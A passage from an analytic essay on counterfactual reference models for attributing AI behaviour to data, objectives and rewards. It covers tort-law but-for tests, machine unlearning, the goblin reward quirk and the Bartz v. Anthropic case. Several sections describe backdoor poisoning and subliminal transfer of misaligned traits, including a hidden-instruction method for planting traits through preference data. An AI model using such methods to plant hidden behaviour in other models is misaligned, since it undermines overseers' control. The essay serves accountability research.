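# Counterfactual reference models for judging AI harms and corrections

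## Training, counterfactuals and the but-for question

A counterfactual reference model is the model a developer would have ended up with if some part of its training had been absent or different. People rely on such a model, usually without naming it, whenever they say that a dataset made a chatbot rude, that a reward led it to flatter users, or that later training fixed the problem. Each of these statements compares the actual model, which the developer trained and whose behaviour is in question, with a reference model, which in most cases nobody has trained. A factor is the part of training whose effect is at issue, such as a data source, an objective or a particular episode of training. Attribution means tracing a behaviour back to one or more factors.

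The comparison is harder than it sounds because "the model without that dataset" doesn't refer to a single model. Knowing what goes into a model helps explain why.

### How a model comes about

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the units. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect, clean and filter text. In pretraining, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which for a language model mostly means predicting the next piece of text. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to respond in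 a particular way. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A real pipeline has more steps than this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one from end to end for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A "midtraining" stage then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the models to handle long documents. Next came supervised fine-tuning, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement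 learning, mostly with rewards that a program can check. Training the larger of the two model sizes took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Renting the cluster for that long would cost roughly $2.75 million, which largely explains why so few reference models exist.

Training also depends on settings, which are choices other than the data and the objective, such as the size of the network and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Developers often pick settings by trial. For example, Ettinger and colleagues ran each fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning stage several times with different learning rates and other settings.

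Checkpoints are saved copies of the model from partway through training. Anyone with the right checkpoint can go back to the point before a factor was introduced and train differently from there. The Olmo team published all of its checkpoints, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from every major stage for a newer open model. Outsiders can rarely do this with the most advanced systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that little is publicly known about how those systems are developed.

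A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 45 new training runs across five model sizes, varied the seed to study two random choices, the starting weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives each of these its own seed. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation in the final prediction error as changing both. The same dataset can therefore yield different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025).

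All of this fits in one line:

M = A(D, O, H; r)

Here A is the training procedure, M is the model it produces, and D is the data. O is the objective that training pushes the model towards, such as accurate prediction in pretraining or high reward in reinforcement learning. H stands for the settings and r for the randomness. The website Data Counterfactuals, which lines up notation from several research fields, writes just A(D) and leaves the rest implicit. That is fine for many purposes, but most disputes about reference models concern the parts it leaves out.

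Since training runs in stages, the line also applies stage by stage, with each checkpoint feeding the next:

M₁ = A₁(M₀, D₁, O₁, H₁; r₁), then M₂ = A₂(M₁, D₂, O₂, H₂; r₂), and so on,

where M₀ is the network with its random starting weights. In reinforcement learning the data for a stage consist partly of the model's own answers, so D₂ or D₃ can itself depend on what happened earlier.

A reference model is then A(D′, O′, H′; r′), where a prime marks anything that may differ from the actual run. The cleanest case changes only D, and Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) built one at a realistic scale in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller Allen Institute model, from the same checkpoint and with the same recipe and seed. Their run used the same chunks of text in the same order, except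 at 24,081 of the 12.2 million chunk positions (about 0.2%), where they substituted their own documents. The institute's published run, which did not include those documents, served as the reference model.

One exposure to a document raised the probability the model gave to each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with a matched document randomly left out of training. But arXiv papers that the researchers had never inserted also became more probable, by about 4% per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. The difference between two models reflects everything that differed between their training runs, so attributing it to one document requires a further comparison.

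### Counterfactuals and the but-for test

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "had the road been dry, the car would have stopped." The website Data Counterfactuals gives the example of a language model trained on fiction, science articles and social media posts, and a second one trained without the science articles. Comparing their performance explores the "no science articles" counterfactual. Such a comparison could be used to make a modest claim about how models trained with and without the articles differ, or an ambitious one about what this very model, with its particular history, would have become without them. *GUDA* (2026), a method for attributing generated images to groups of training data, explicitly uses "counterfactual" in the modest sense, to mean a comparison of models trained with and without a group. Retraining gives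 direct evidence for the modest claim, but it supports the ambitious one only with extra assumptions, especially about what stays the same.

The but-for test is a counterfactual test of causation, under which a factor is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, an essay on tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), calls the test "remarkably persistent" despite decades of criticism and quotes David Hume's version, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Wagner also distinguishes the question regulators ask before harm occurs, how likely a type of act is to cause a type of harm, from the one courts ask afterward, whether a particular act caused a particular harm given everything that has since come to light. The but-for test addresses the courts' question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's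 *Causation in the Law* attributes the test's appeal to our concern with whether an act made a difference or the harm would have happened anyway. Passing the test establishes only cause in fact. Liability also requires proximate cause, roughly a close enough connection between act and harm, and scholars disagree about whether that second requirement concerns causation at all.

A factor is a but-for cause of a model's behaviour if the actual model shows the behaviour and the reference model does not. When the behaviour is measured as a rate, the comparison gives a difference between two rates, and someone has to decide how large a difference counts. The but-for test is also known to give strange answers under overdetermination, when two causes are present and either would have been enough on its own.

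### Responsibility and correction

Reference models can also guide corrections, a use that has little to do with blame. A developer who corrects a model by retraining, further training or machine unlearning (altering a finished model to remove the effect of some data) needs a target, and often that target is again "the model we would have had without this". The reference model used to settle responsibility can sometimes serve as this target too, but a case from 2026 shows how the two can differ.

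OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to score answers with a creature word above answers to the same problem without one. The habit then spread to conversations that did not use the personality.

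The reference model for judging whether the reward caused the habit is one trained without the reward, or with a version that neither favors nor penalizes mentions of goblins, and otherwise as before, including any goblins in the rest of its data. OpenAI reports no such training run. Its evidence from the reward's scores and from tracking the words over the course of training makes a good circumstantial case.

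To correct the behavior, OpenAI removed the reward signal and also filtered training data containing creature words. The filtering mattered because a search had found many such examples in the fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's own answers become training material. The responsibility question therefore changes only O, while the correction changes both O and D. Swapping the two reference models would make both answers wrong. A comparison with the filtered model would attribute every excess mention of goblins to the reward, including any that came from unrelated text. And a developer who removed the reward but kept the old fine-tuning data might well find that some of the excess mentions remained.

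### An invented example

The goblin case is real but untidy, and nobody outside OpenAI knows its full recipe. A small invented case is easier to reason about. Suppose a company's chatbot gives harmful advice in 12% of test conversations. Investigators have three suspects:

- F, a forum scrape: posts that the company copied from a public web forum.
- V, a vendor dataset: text that the company bought, with content similar to the forum's.
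- R, an approval reward: a reward in reinforcement learning that scores answers by how much users approve of them.

F and V are parts of D, and R is part of O. We stipulate that the rate is 12% when R is present along with F, V or both, and 2% otherwise. Each of the three factors can be present or absent, so there are eight possible models.

| Forum scrape F | Vendor dataset V | Approval reward R | Harmful advice |
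|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present | 12% (the actual model) |
| present | absent | present | 12% |
| absent | present | present | 12% |
| absent | absent | present | 2% |
| present | present | absent | 2% |
| present | absent | absent | 2% |
| absent | present | absent | 2% |
| absent | absent | absent | 2% |

### What "the model without F" leaves open

The table doesn't distinguish between the many things "absent" can mean in an actual training run. The choice among them can change the answer even when every calculation is correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using a classifier of clothing images simple enough to have a single best solution, so that they could compute the effects of training examples exactly or almost exactly. They ranked the examples by influence, then varied one part of the question at a time: the behaviour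 they measured, the change they made to an example, or the training process that followed. Changing any one of the three could reorder the ranking substantially. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, which deals with models that help to generate their own training data, adds that an investigator must also decide in advance how to treat later data. Together with the notation above, that makes six choices to make about "the model without F".

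1. What counts as F? It could be only the file that the company scraped, or also copies of the same posts in other sources, or also text that another model wrote on the basis of them.
2. What fills the gap? If nothing does, the run is shorter. The company could instead repeat some of the remaining data or bring in new text. Banaei and colleagues replaced chunk for chunk, so both of their models processed the same number of tokens.
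3. What else stays as it was? Someone may have tuned the learning rate with F in the mix, and without F the company might have bought more from the vendor. There is also the starting point: random weights, or the last checkpoint before F came in.
4. Which random choices apply? Reusing the seed gives one closely matched twin, though if F simply disappears, the same seed may shuffle the shorter dataset into a different order. Using many seeds gives a whole spread of models, and "the model without F" becomes an average or a range.
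5. What happens to data that the model helped to produce after it met F? An investigator can keep them as they were (replay) or let the altered model gather them anew (recollection). Rege shows that the later data are the same either way if they never depended on the model, and that otherwise the two methods can give opposite answers.
6. Which behaviour, and how measured? Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on science questions, having given some examples wrong answers and others explanations that did not match. Scores based on the model's answers picked out the wrong-answer examples well, and scores based on its explanations hardly picked them out at all. For the mismatched explanations the preference reversed. "Harmful advice in 12% of test conversations" likewise depends on who wrote the conversations and on what the graders counted as harm.

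## Deciding what to remove: examples, sources, concepts and derived data

"Without this data" can mean at least four things. Investigators could leave out specific examples, everything from one source, every example of a concept wherever it appears, or any of these plus whatever people and models later derived from it. The choice can decide the verdict. Suppose the invented chatbot's harmful advice comes from posts that recommend dangerous doses of common medicines, 600 of them in the forum scrape and 400 in the vendor dataset. Suppose also that, with the approval reward still in place, the rate of harmful advice stays at 12% as long as at least 50 of these posts are in the training data. Below 50, the rate falls linearly, reaching 2% when none are left. Investigators have found only 20 of the posts so far, all on the forum.

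| What the reference model lacks | Dosing posts left | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 posts found so far | 980 | 12% |
| The whole forum scrape | 400 | 12% |
| Every dosing post in either dataset | 0 | 2% |
| The forum scrape and everything derived from it, if the vendor produced its text by paraphrasing the forum | 0 | 2% |

The removed data are a but-for cause of the harmful advice only in the rows that end in 2%. Removing the whole forum also removes all its harmless posts, so that reference model may differ from the actual one in ways unrelated to medicine, and it is still trained on the vendor's 400 bad posts.

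### Untraining and unlearning

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have used "machine unlearning" for two different problems. Both start from a forget set, S, which contains the examples submitted for removal. Untraining aims for the model that the training procedure A produces from the data D without S, written A(D \ S). Unlearning aims for A(D \ S-full), where S-full contains every example in D of the behaviour that S illustrates.

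The names "untraining" and "unlearning" follow an older distinction between training, which reduces a model's error on a finite dataset, and learning, which reduces its expected error on the whole range of cases that the dataset samples. A person who asks a company to delete their records from a model is asking for untraining. Removing a model's ability to help build weapons, starting from a set of sample questions, is unlearning, because the questions are only a sample of what must be removed. If S already contains every example of the behaviour, the two targets are the same. Each target is a distribution over models, and researchers often use two tolerances, ε and δ, to state how close a corrected model must come to it.

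Whether untraining changes anything depends on how much the model owes to the particular examples in S. Triantafillou and colleagues use two scores for this. The memorization score, which comes from Vitaly Feldman, measures an example's effect on the model's answer to that same example:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f from A(D) − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], f from A(D \ {xᵢ})

Here f is a trained model, xᵢ is the example's input, yᵢ is its label, and the probabilities range over the randomness of training. If a dataset contains a photo of a cat with the label "chair", models that trained on it may well answer "chair" and models that didn't will not, so the score is close to 1. An ordinary cat photo with the right label scores close to 0, because the other cat photos teach the same thing. The cross-influence score measures the effect of example i on the answer to a different example, j:

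xinf(A, D, i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f from A(D) − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ], f from A(D \ {xᵢ})

Suppose the chatbot answers x, a question about a dose, with the dangerous answer y 12% of the time. Removing one dosing post leaves 999 and the rate is still 12%, so that post's memorization score is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. Its cross-influence on the other dosing questions is also zero. Untraining the 20 posts that investigators have found leaves 980 and the rate doesn't change, so a developer could untrain them by leaving the model unchanged. Unlearning the behaviour that the 20 posts illustrate requires a large change, because the result has to match a model that gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time. By contrast, suppose a single forum post gives somebody's phone number. If models trained on it repeat the number 80% of the time and models trained without it never do, the post's memorization score is 0.8,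 and untraining it removes the number without affecting anything else.

Removing a group of examples can change a model even when each example has a very low memorization score. Each score measures the effect of removing one example while keeping all the others, so the scores can't be added up to give the effect of removing the group. Each of the 1,000 dosing posts scores zero, so investigators who tested them one at a time would clear them all, yet untraining all 1,000 takes the rate from 12% to 2%. Triantafillou and colleagues say that untraining can leave the model alone if S contains only examples with very low scores, which is right for the 20 posts but not for every S. They come close to making this point about groups when they note that the guarantee of differential privacy, a way of training that limits the effect of any single example, weakens as the number of deleted examples grows.

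### When investigators find only some of the bad data

In practice S is usually smaller than S-full because nobody has found the rest. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, tested how well retraining works when a developer has found only some of the bad data. They poisoned 1% of an image dataset (500 images) by adding a small white patch to each and relabelling it as class zero, which teaches a model to put anything with the patch in that class. They then removed between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement on images with the patch unless they had removed at least 80% of the poisoned images. In another test they swapped labels between cats and dogs, and retraining helped steadily more as they removed a larger share of the mislabelled images.

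Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, attribute the difference to how regular the bad data are. A patch that always appears with the same wrong label is a simple pattern, and a few remaining examples can teach it to the model again. Random mislabelling has no pattern to learn, so the remaining examples damage little beyond the model's answers on those same examples. Harmful behaviour in a chatbot is probably closer to the patch, since its tendency to generalize is what worries people.

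These results are usually read as a problem for correction, but they are equally a problem for attribution. An investigator who found 70% of the poisoned images, retrained without them and saw the backdoor survive could wrongly conclude that the poison was not to blame. The calculation would be correct, but the reference model would still have been trained on the remaining 150 poisoned images.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the known bad examples, can sometimes do better than retraining. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed the effect of the poison when the developer had found only 10% of it. But it did not reduce the effect of the swapped labels, and in the poisoning tests it lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points on one of the standard datasets. A method like this may move a model towards A(D \ S-full), but without the full set,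 nobody can train A(D \ S-full) to check.

### Concepts without a clear boundary

More searching also can't settle what belongs in S-full, because a handful of examples doesn't determine which concept they are examples of. The 20 posts could stand for dangerous doses, bad medical advice, or confident claims by people with no qualifications. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that S does not pick out a unique behaviour when it is only part of S-full, and they offer their definition of unlearning as a sketch. They also note that some capabilities have no natural set of examples to remove, such as edge detection, which an image model may learn from many different pictures. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users may be similar, since agreement runs through so much ordinary conversation. If so, it might be impossible to train a "model without the data that taught it to agree".

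Liu (2024) raises a related difficulty in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*. The fact that Joe Biden was the US president appeared in news articles, books and text messages, and it isn't obvious what a model trained without them should take Biden to be, if not a politician. Several answers are plausible, and they can lead to very different measurements of how far a given model is from the target.

Triantafillou and colleagues answer two objections to drawing the distinction. The first is that researchers already separate "data unlearning" from "concept unlearning". They reply that nobody has defined those terms precisely, and that it is unclear whether the terms describe the method or the result. Deleting one data point might change nothing or remove a whole concept, and "data unlearning" could cover both. The second objection is that each paper can state which problem it studies. They concede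 that coordinating a large field is hard, but argue that shared definitions would make results easier to compare.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning". They would keep the term for deleting a precisely listed set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, so the two papers use the same word for opposite things. Yoon and colleagues' reason matters more than the choice of word. They argue that where a behaviour begins and ends is a matter of policy. For example, the training data doesn't determine whether a model that "forgets bomb-making" should lose only the step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry too.

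This seems right, and it affects blame. Whoever defines S-full also defines the accusation, because "dangerous dosing posts caused this" and "bad medical posts caused this" require different reference models and could get different answers. The definition by Triantafillou and colleagues is still useful once somebody has chosen S-full, because it specifies exactly which model to compare with. It would be sensible to write down the boundary of S-full before training any reference model, so that nobody can redraw it to suit the result.

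### Descendants of the data

Triantafillou and colleagues recall that Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang, who coined "unlearning" in 2015, wanted systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages". A dataset's lineage includes quotations and paraphrases of it, text written by a model trained on it, labels or scores from that model, and other models that learned from any of these. Models often learn this way through distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. OpenAI's goblins spread partly through such descendants.

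Searching descendants for the unwanted content can fail to catch what they pass on, as experiments on subliminal learning show. Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a student model on the remaining data, and the student came to favour owls too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, note that harmful traits also passed to students trained on the numbers, code or written reasoning of a misaligned teacher (one that gives harmful or deceptive answers).

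In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the animal experiment. They instructed a teacher to love cats, collected 100,000 of its number sequences, and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers. When asked which animal they love, students named a cat in 42% of answers, against 8% for the original model. But students of a teacher instructed to hate cats also named a cat in 39% of answers. In that case the students mostly learned the topic of cats rather than the teacher's attitude to them, although for the colour crimson the attitude made a large difference.

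Students also don't always pick up the teacher's exact trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared 30 answers for each teacher, and in 75.3% of 900 tests some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, when a teacher favours emerald, "green" can gain more than "emerald". So checking the student only for the source's exact behaviour could miss a real effect.

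Askin and colleagues studied a trait closer to the concerns of a court or a regulator. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a narrow set of harmful answers to make a teacher, which then gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test questions on average. The original model did so for 6.7%. Students started from the original model and learned from the teacher on harmless prompts:

| How the student learned | Misaligned answers |
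|---|---|
| Trained on the teacher's answers, after filtering | 57.6% |
| Matched the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, on filtered answers | 71.5% |
| Wrote its own answers, with the teacher only scoring each token | 67.2% |

In the last row the teacher wrote none of the text. When Askin and colleagues used maths problems instead, the rates fell to between 24.5% and 31.8%. The rate was still 21.8% when the student learned from the dataset's own correct solutions and the teacher supplied only probabilities. The 6.7% figure comes from a model with no further training, but a stricter reference would be a student that learned in the same way from an aligned teacher. In another experiment, Askin and colleagues used aligned teachers to repair misaligned students, and rates fell close to the original model's, so the teaching method itself is unlikely to have been the cause.

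A model can influence the students trained on its data even if it only chooses among texts that other people wrote. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a model with a hidden instruction selects pairs of answers from an existing preference dataset. Training on the selected pairs strengthens the trait described in the instruction, even in students built on a different model.

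### Does the teacher have to share a starting model with the student?

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences did not pass the trait between models with independent starting weights. Their theoretical explanation is that, under suitable conditions, a training step that imitates the teacher's outputs moves a student in the teacher's direction if both began from the same weights. In November 2026, Amjith and colleagues still state a shared starting model as a requirement.

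Evidence from a month earlier suggests that this is too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students with controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, the student ended up with a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than every control in 97% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and data order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some preference also passed between models of different sizes and designs. These are small models, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general command of language suffered. However, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities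 instead of its numbers, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage.

A shared starting point is not strictly necessary, but it makes a very large difference for ordinary-looking text. Companies often build a new model from an earlier model's checkpoint and train it on that model's outputs, so the case for tracing descendants is strongest within a company's own pipeline.

Tang and colleagues also found that the PolyPythias models released as having different starting weights had not been initialized with different seeds, and had to train two replacements. Anyone who uses a published model as a reference model should check that it differs from the actual model as described.

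### Should the reference model lack the descendants too?

The but-for test gives the basic argument for removing derived data. If the forum had never existed, a paraphrase of it wouldn't exist either, so a reference model that keeps the paraphrase represents a world that could not have come about. In the invented case, the forum is therefore a but-for cause only if the vendor paraphrased it rather than writing its text independently.

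Keeping descendants of the removed data would also reward developers for laundering it. Yoon and colleagues discuss a developer who trains a model on another company's reasoning traces (worked solutions written by its model) without permission and must later remove their influence. They argue that removal should be judged by whether the model has lost the gain in mathematical ability, not by whether it still recites the traces. Suppose the developer had meanwhile used the improved model to write a million new solutions. Retraining without the original traces but with the new solutions could preserve much of the gain. A deletion order that lists only the traces would permit this, even under Yoon and colleagues' strict definition, because that definition requires removing only what is listed.

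However, it is unclear where to stop tracing derived data. Liu points out that a newspaper asking for the removal of its articles can't list every quotation and secondary transformation of them. Most derived data also has many sources. If a teacher model was trained on 20 dosing posts among billions of other documents, the posts contributed very little to its outputs, and deleting all those outputs would remove far more than that contribution. The resulting model would be a poor basis for estimating the posts' effect.

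The second of these objections applies only to deleting descendants outright, and a developer can often remake them instead. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning For Distillation* (2025) describes how to do this after a developer removes someone's data from the teacher. The developer updates the labels produced by the affected parts of the teacher, then retrains the corresponding part of the student. This works because the developer divided both models' training into separate pieces beforehand, which developers of large language models rarely do. Remaking the descendants also requires deciding what the altered teacher would have produced, so it raises all the same questions about what replaces the missing data.

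For some questions, the descendants should be kept. An engineer deciding whether to include the forum in the next training run should hold any existing store of synthetic text fixed, because it will be there either way. For a claim about responsibility, the better default is to trace descendants as far as the records go, inside or outside the company, and to remake those that depended on the source. Tracing only within the company would be easier, but investigators would then clear the forum of responsibility in the case where the vendor had copied it. If the vendor kept no records and nobody can tell where its text came from, investigators should report both figures, 12% and 2%, and state which history each is based on.

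## Deciding what stands in its place and what stays fixed

After investigators decide what to remove from a model's training, they have to specify what the company would have done instead. They could assume the company replaced the removed part with nothing, but few companies would have done that, and the comparison can lead investigators to blame lawful conduct. Courts have long faced the same problem in cases about cars and warning labels, and much of their solution also applies to training.

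### Correcting only what was wrong

Robertson, in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, describes a careful version of the but-for inquiry for negligence cases, which concern harm done through carelessness. It has four steps:

1. Identify the injury that the lawsuit is about.
2. Identify the conduct that the plaintiff calls negligent.
3. Imagine that conduct corrected just far enough to make it non-negligent, and change nothing else.
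4. Ask whether the plaintiff would then probably have escaped the injury.

One of Robertson's examples is a speeding motorist who hits a pedestrian and argues that he couldn't have stopped even at a safe speed. To use invented numbers, suppose the safe speed is 50 km/h and the motorist drives at 70, takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs about 46 metres to stop from 70 km/h and about 28 metres from 50. If the pedestrian steps out 35 metres ahead, the speeding is a but-for cause of the collision, because a car at the safe speed would have stopped in time. If she steps out 20 metres ahead, the speeding is not a but-for cause, because the car would have hit her even at the safe speed.

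The speeding might still be a but-for cause of her death. In the 20-metre case, the speeding car hits her at about 69 km/h, and the slower car would have hit her at about 37 km/h, which she might well have survived. So the answer depends on the first step as much as on the third.

If the motorist had stayed at home, there would have been no collision at either distance, so the driving counts as a cause in both cases, as it would for even the most careful driver. That is true, but it doesn't help decide whether the speeding mattered. In *Causation*, Wright and Puppe (2016) reject the but-for test as a general account of causation, but they agree with Robertson on this point and require that the "wrongful aspect" of the conduct caused the injury.

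"Change nothing else" doesn't specify when the correction begins. If the motorist had kept to 50 km/h for the whole trip, he would have been far back down the road when the pedestrian stepped out, and there would have been no collision even in the 20-metre case. But he would also have missed her by driving at 90 km/h, since he would already have gone past. Being at that spot at that moment was a coincidence, and speed limits don't exist to prevent coincidences of that kind. Wright and Puppe describe a limit on legal responsibility that would deal with this by requiring the injury to come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. A simpler way to avoid the problem is to start the correction shortly before the danger appears.

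Training runs have the same problem. Removing a dataset at the beginning can shift the order of everything that follows, and some of the resulting differences will be unrelated to the dataset's contents. Starting from the last checkpoint before the dataset was introduced, and swapping the text in place, is like slowing the car just before the pedestrian appears.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Suppose the forum scrape in the invented chatbot case makes up 10 billion of the 100 billion tokens in one training stage. The simplest reference model is trained without it. The stage then has 90 billion tokens, so the model gets about 10% fewer updates. Every other source also makes up a larger share of the mix. If the vendor dataset was 18% of the original mix, it is now 20%. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, so whoever trains the reference model also has to decide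 whether to stop the original schedule early or compress it to fit the shorter run. A difference between the two models could come from any of these changes.

Replacing the forum with neutral text of equal length avoids all of this, and Banaei and colleagues did something similar when they swapped their documents in chunk for chunk. The trouble is that no text is neutral about everything. Let D₀ be the rest of the data, G the replacement text and b the behaviour that investigators measure. Then

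effect of F compared with G = b(A(D₀ ∪ F)) − b(A(D₀ ∪ G))

and plain deletion is the case where G is empty. Suppose the replacement comes from a medical encyclopedia, and its correct doses partly offset the vendor's 400 bad posts, so that harmful advice falls from 12% to 9%. The formula gives the forum an effect of 3 points. But plain deletion leaves the rate at 12%, so those 3 points are better described as the encyclopedia's benefit than as the forum's harm. Investigators can guard against this by trying several replacements from different subjects and checking whether the answer changes.

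The third option is to replace the forum scrape with the same posts, lawfully obtained. If the complaint is that the company copied the forum without permission, the correction only has to add permission. The model is still trained on exactly the same text, so the rate stays at 12%, and it would do so even if the vendor dataset had never existed. The missing permission therefore did not cause the dangerous advice, though it may have cost the forum's owners a licence fee.

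The right replacement therefore depends on what the company is accused of doing wrong. Another possible complaint is that it failed to screen its data for dangerous doses. Correcting that means adding the filter a reasonably careful company would have used, which would still miss some of them. As before, the two datasets together contain 1,000 dosing posts, and the rate starts to fall only when fewer than 50 remain.

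| Alleged wrong | Correction | Dosing posts left | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the forum without permission | The same posts, under licence | 1,000 | 12% |
| Used the forum at all | Neutral text in its place | 400 | 12% |
| Did not screen either dataset | A filter that catches 90% of dosing posts | 100 | 12% |
| Did not screen either dataset | A filter that catches 97% of dosing posts | 30 | 8% |

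If careful companies use filters that catch 90%, this company's carelessness made no difference to the rate, just as the motorist's speeding made no difference to whether he hit the pedestrian at 20 metres. If they use filters that catch 97%, the carelessness accounts for 4 points. It never accounts for the full 10, because that would require a filter that misses nothing. In a similar example from Robertson, a man hurts himself by using a product dangerously and sues the manufacturer for not warning him, but admits that he would not have read a warning. The judge will probably rule against him on causation.

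### Pirated and purchased books

A copyright case shows that a wrong in collecting data may have little to do with the resulting model. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had downloaded over seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. In 2024 Anthropic began buying millions of print books, often second-hand, and scanning them. Some were titles it had already downloaded, including all six of the authors' books that the court lists as pirated, such as Andrea Bartz's novel *The Herd*.

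Before training on a book, engineers removed headers, footers and page numbers and converted the text to tokens. A pirated ebook and a scan of the same novel then differ little except for scanning errors and changes between editions. A model trained on the scans would probably behave almost exactly like one trained on the pirated files, and any remaining difference could easily be smaller than the difference produced by retraining with a new random seed. If so, the piracy was not a but-for cause of much that the model trained on pirated files does. The court did not compare any models, and its reasoning did not require it to.

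The court held that training on the books was fair use, meaning a use that copyright law allows without the owner's consent, and that scanning the purchased books was too. It found the harm in Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies, which was not fair use because those copies displaced sales "copy for copy". Anthropic argued that it could have borrowed the books or bought used copies, in which case the authors would have received nothing. The judge, William Alsup, replied that Anthropic "did not do those things". He wrote that buying a book later would not excuse having pirated it, though it might affect the amount of damages. So a lawful route to the same model does not make the piracy lawful, and only narrows down which consequences the piracy had.

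Anthropic could lawfully have licensed the books from publishers, bought new copies or bought used ones. The text would have been nearly the same in each case, but the authors would have received very different amounts. The choice among these alternatives hardly matters for a claim about the model's behaviour, but it matters a great deal for a claim about money. Patent law has a related idea for such claims, called "non-infringing alternatives".

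If Anthropic had had to pay for its books in 2021, it might have collected far fewer. The minimal correction holds everything else constant, so it assumes the same books. That seems the better choice for judging the piracy, since otherwise the verdict would depend on speculation about the company's budget. But it is also reasonable to ask how much these books contribute to the model, and answering that requires a reference model trained without them. The court accepted that Anthropic could have trained without these books, or without any books, by spending more on things like staff writers and extra rounds of training. The company had also tested how subsets of both the pirated and the scanned books affected training, so it may already have some of the relevant comparisons.

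The parties settled before the planned trial over the pirated library. The Associated Press, in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), reported that Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them. The payment per book is flat, so it doesn't depend on how any book affected a model. The court gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and the first payments were likely to go out in the week of November 23, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

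One settlement term complicates using this case as an example. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary from one of the authors' law firms, says that Anthropic agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from the two largest pirate libraries and certified that it had used nothing from them in any commercial model. The court had found that Anthropic trained some language models on parts of both libraries. Both can be true if Anthropic never sold those models. In that case, swapping or deleting the files would make no direct difference to the commercial models, although something derived from the unsold models could still have reached the commercial ones.

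### Replacing a reward

An objective is harder to remove than a dataset, because training with no objective is impossible. In pretraining, a network with nothing to predict has no error to reduce, so its weights stay random. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. Common methods change the weights according to how much better an answer scored than the average answer to the same question:

change in weights ∝ (r(x, y) − r̄(x)) ∇ log π(y | x)

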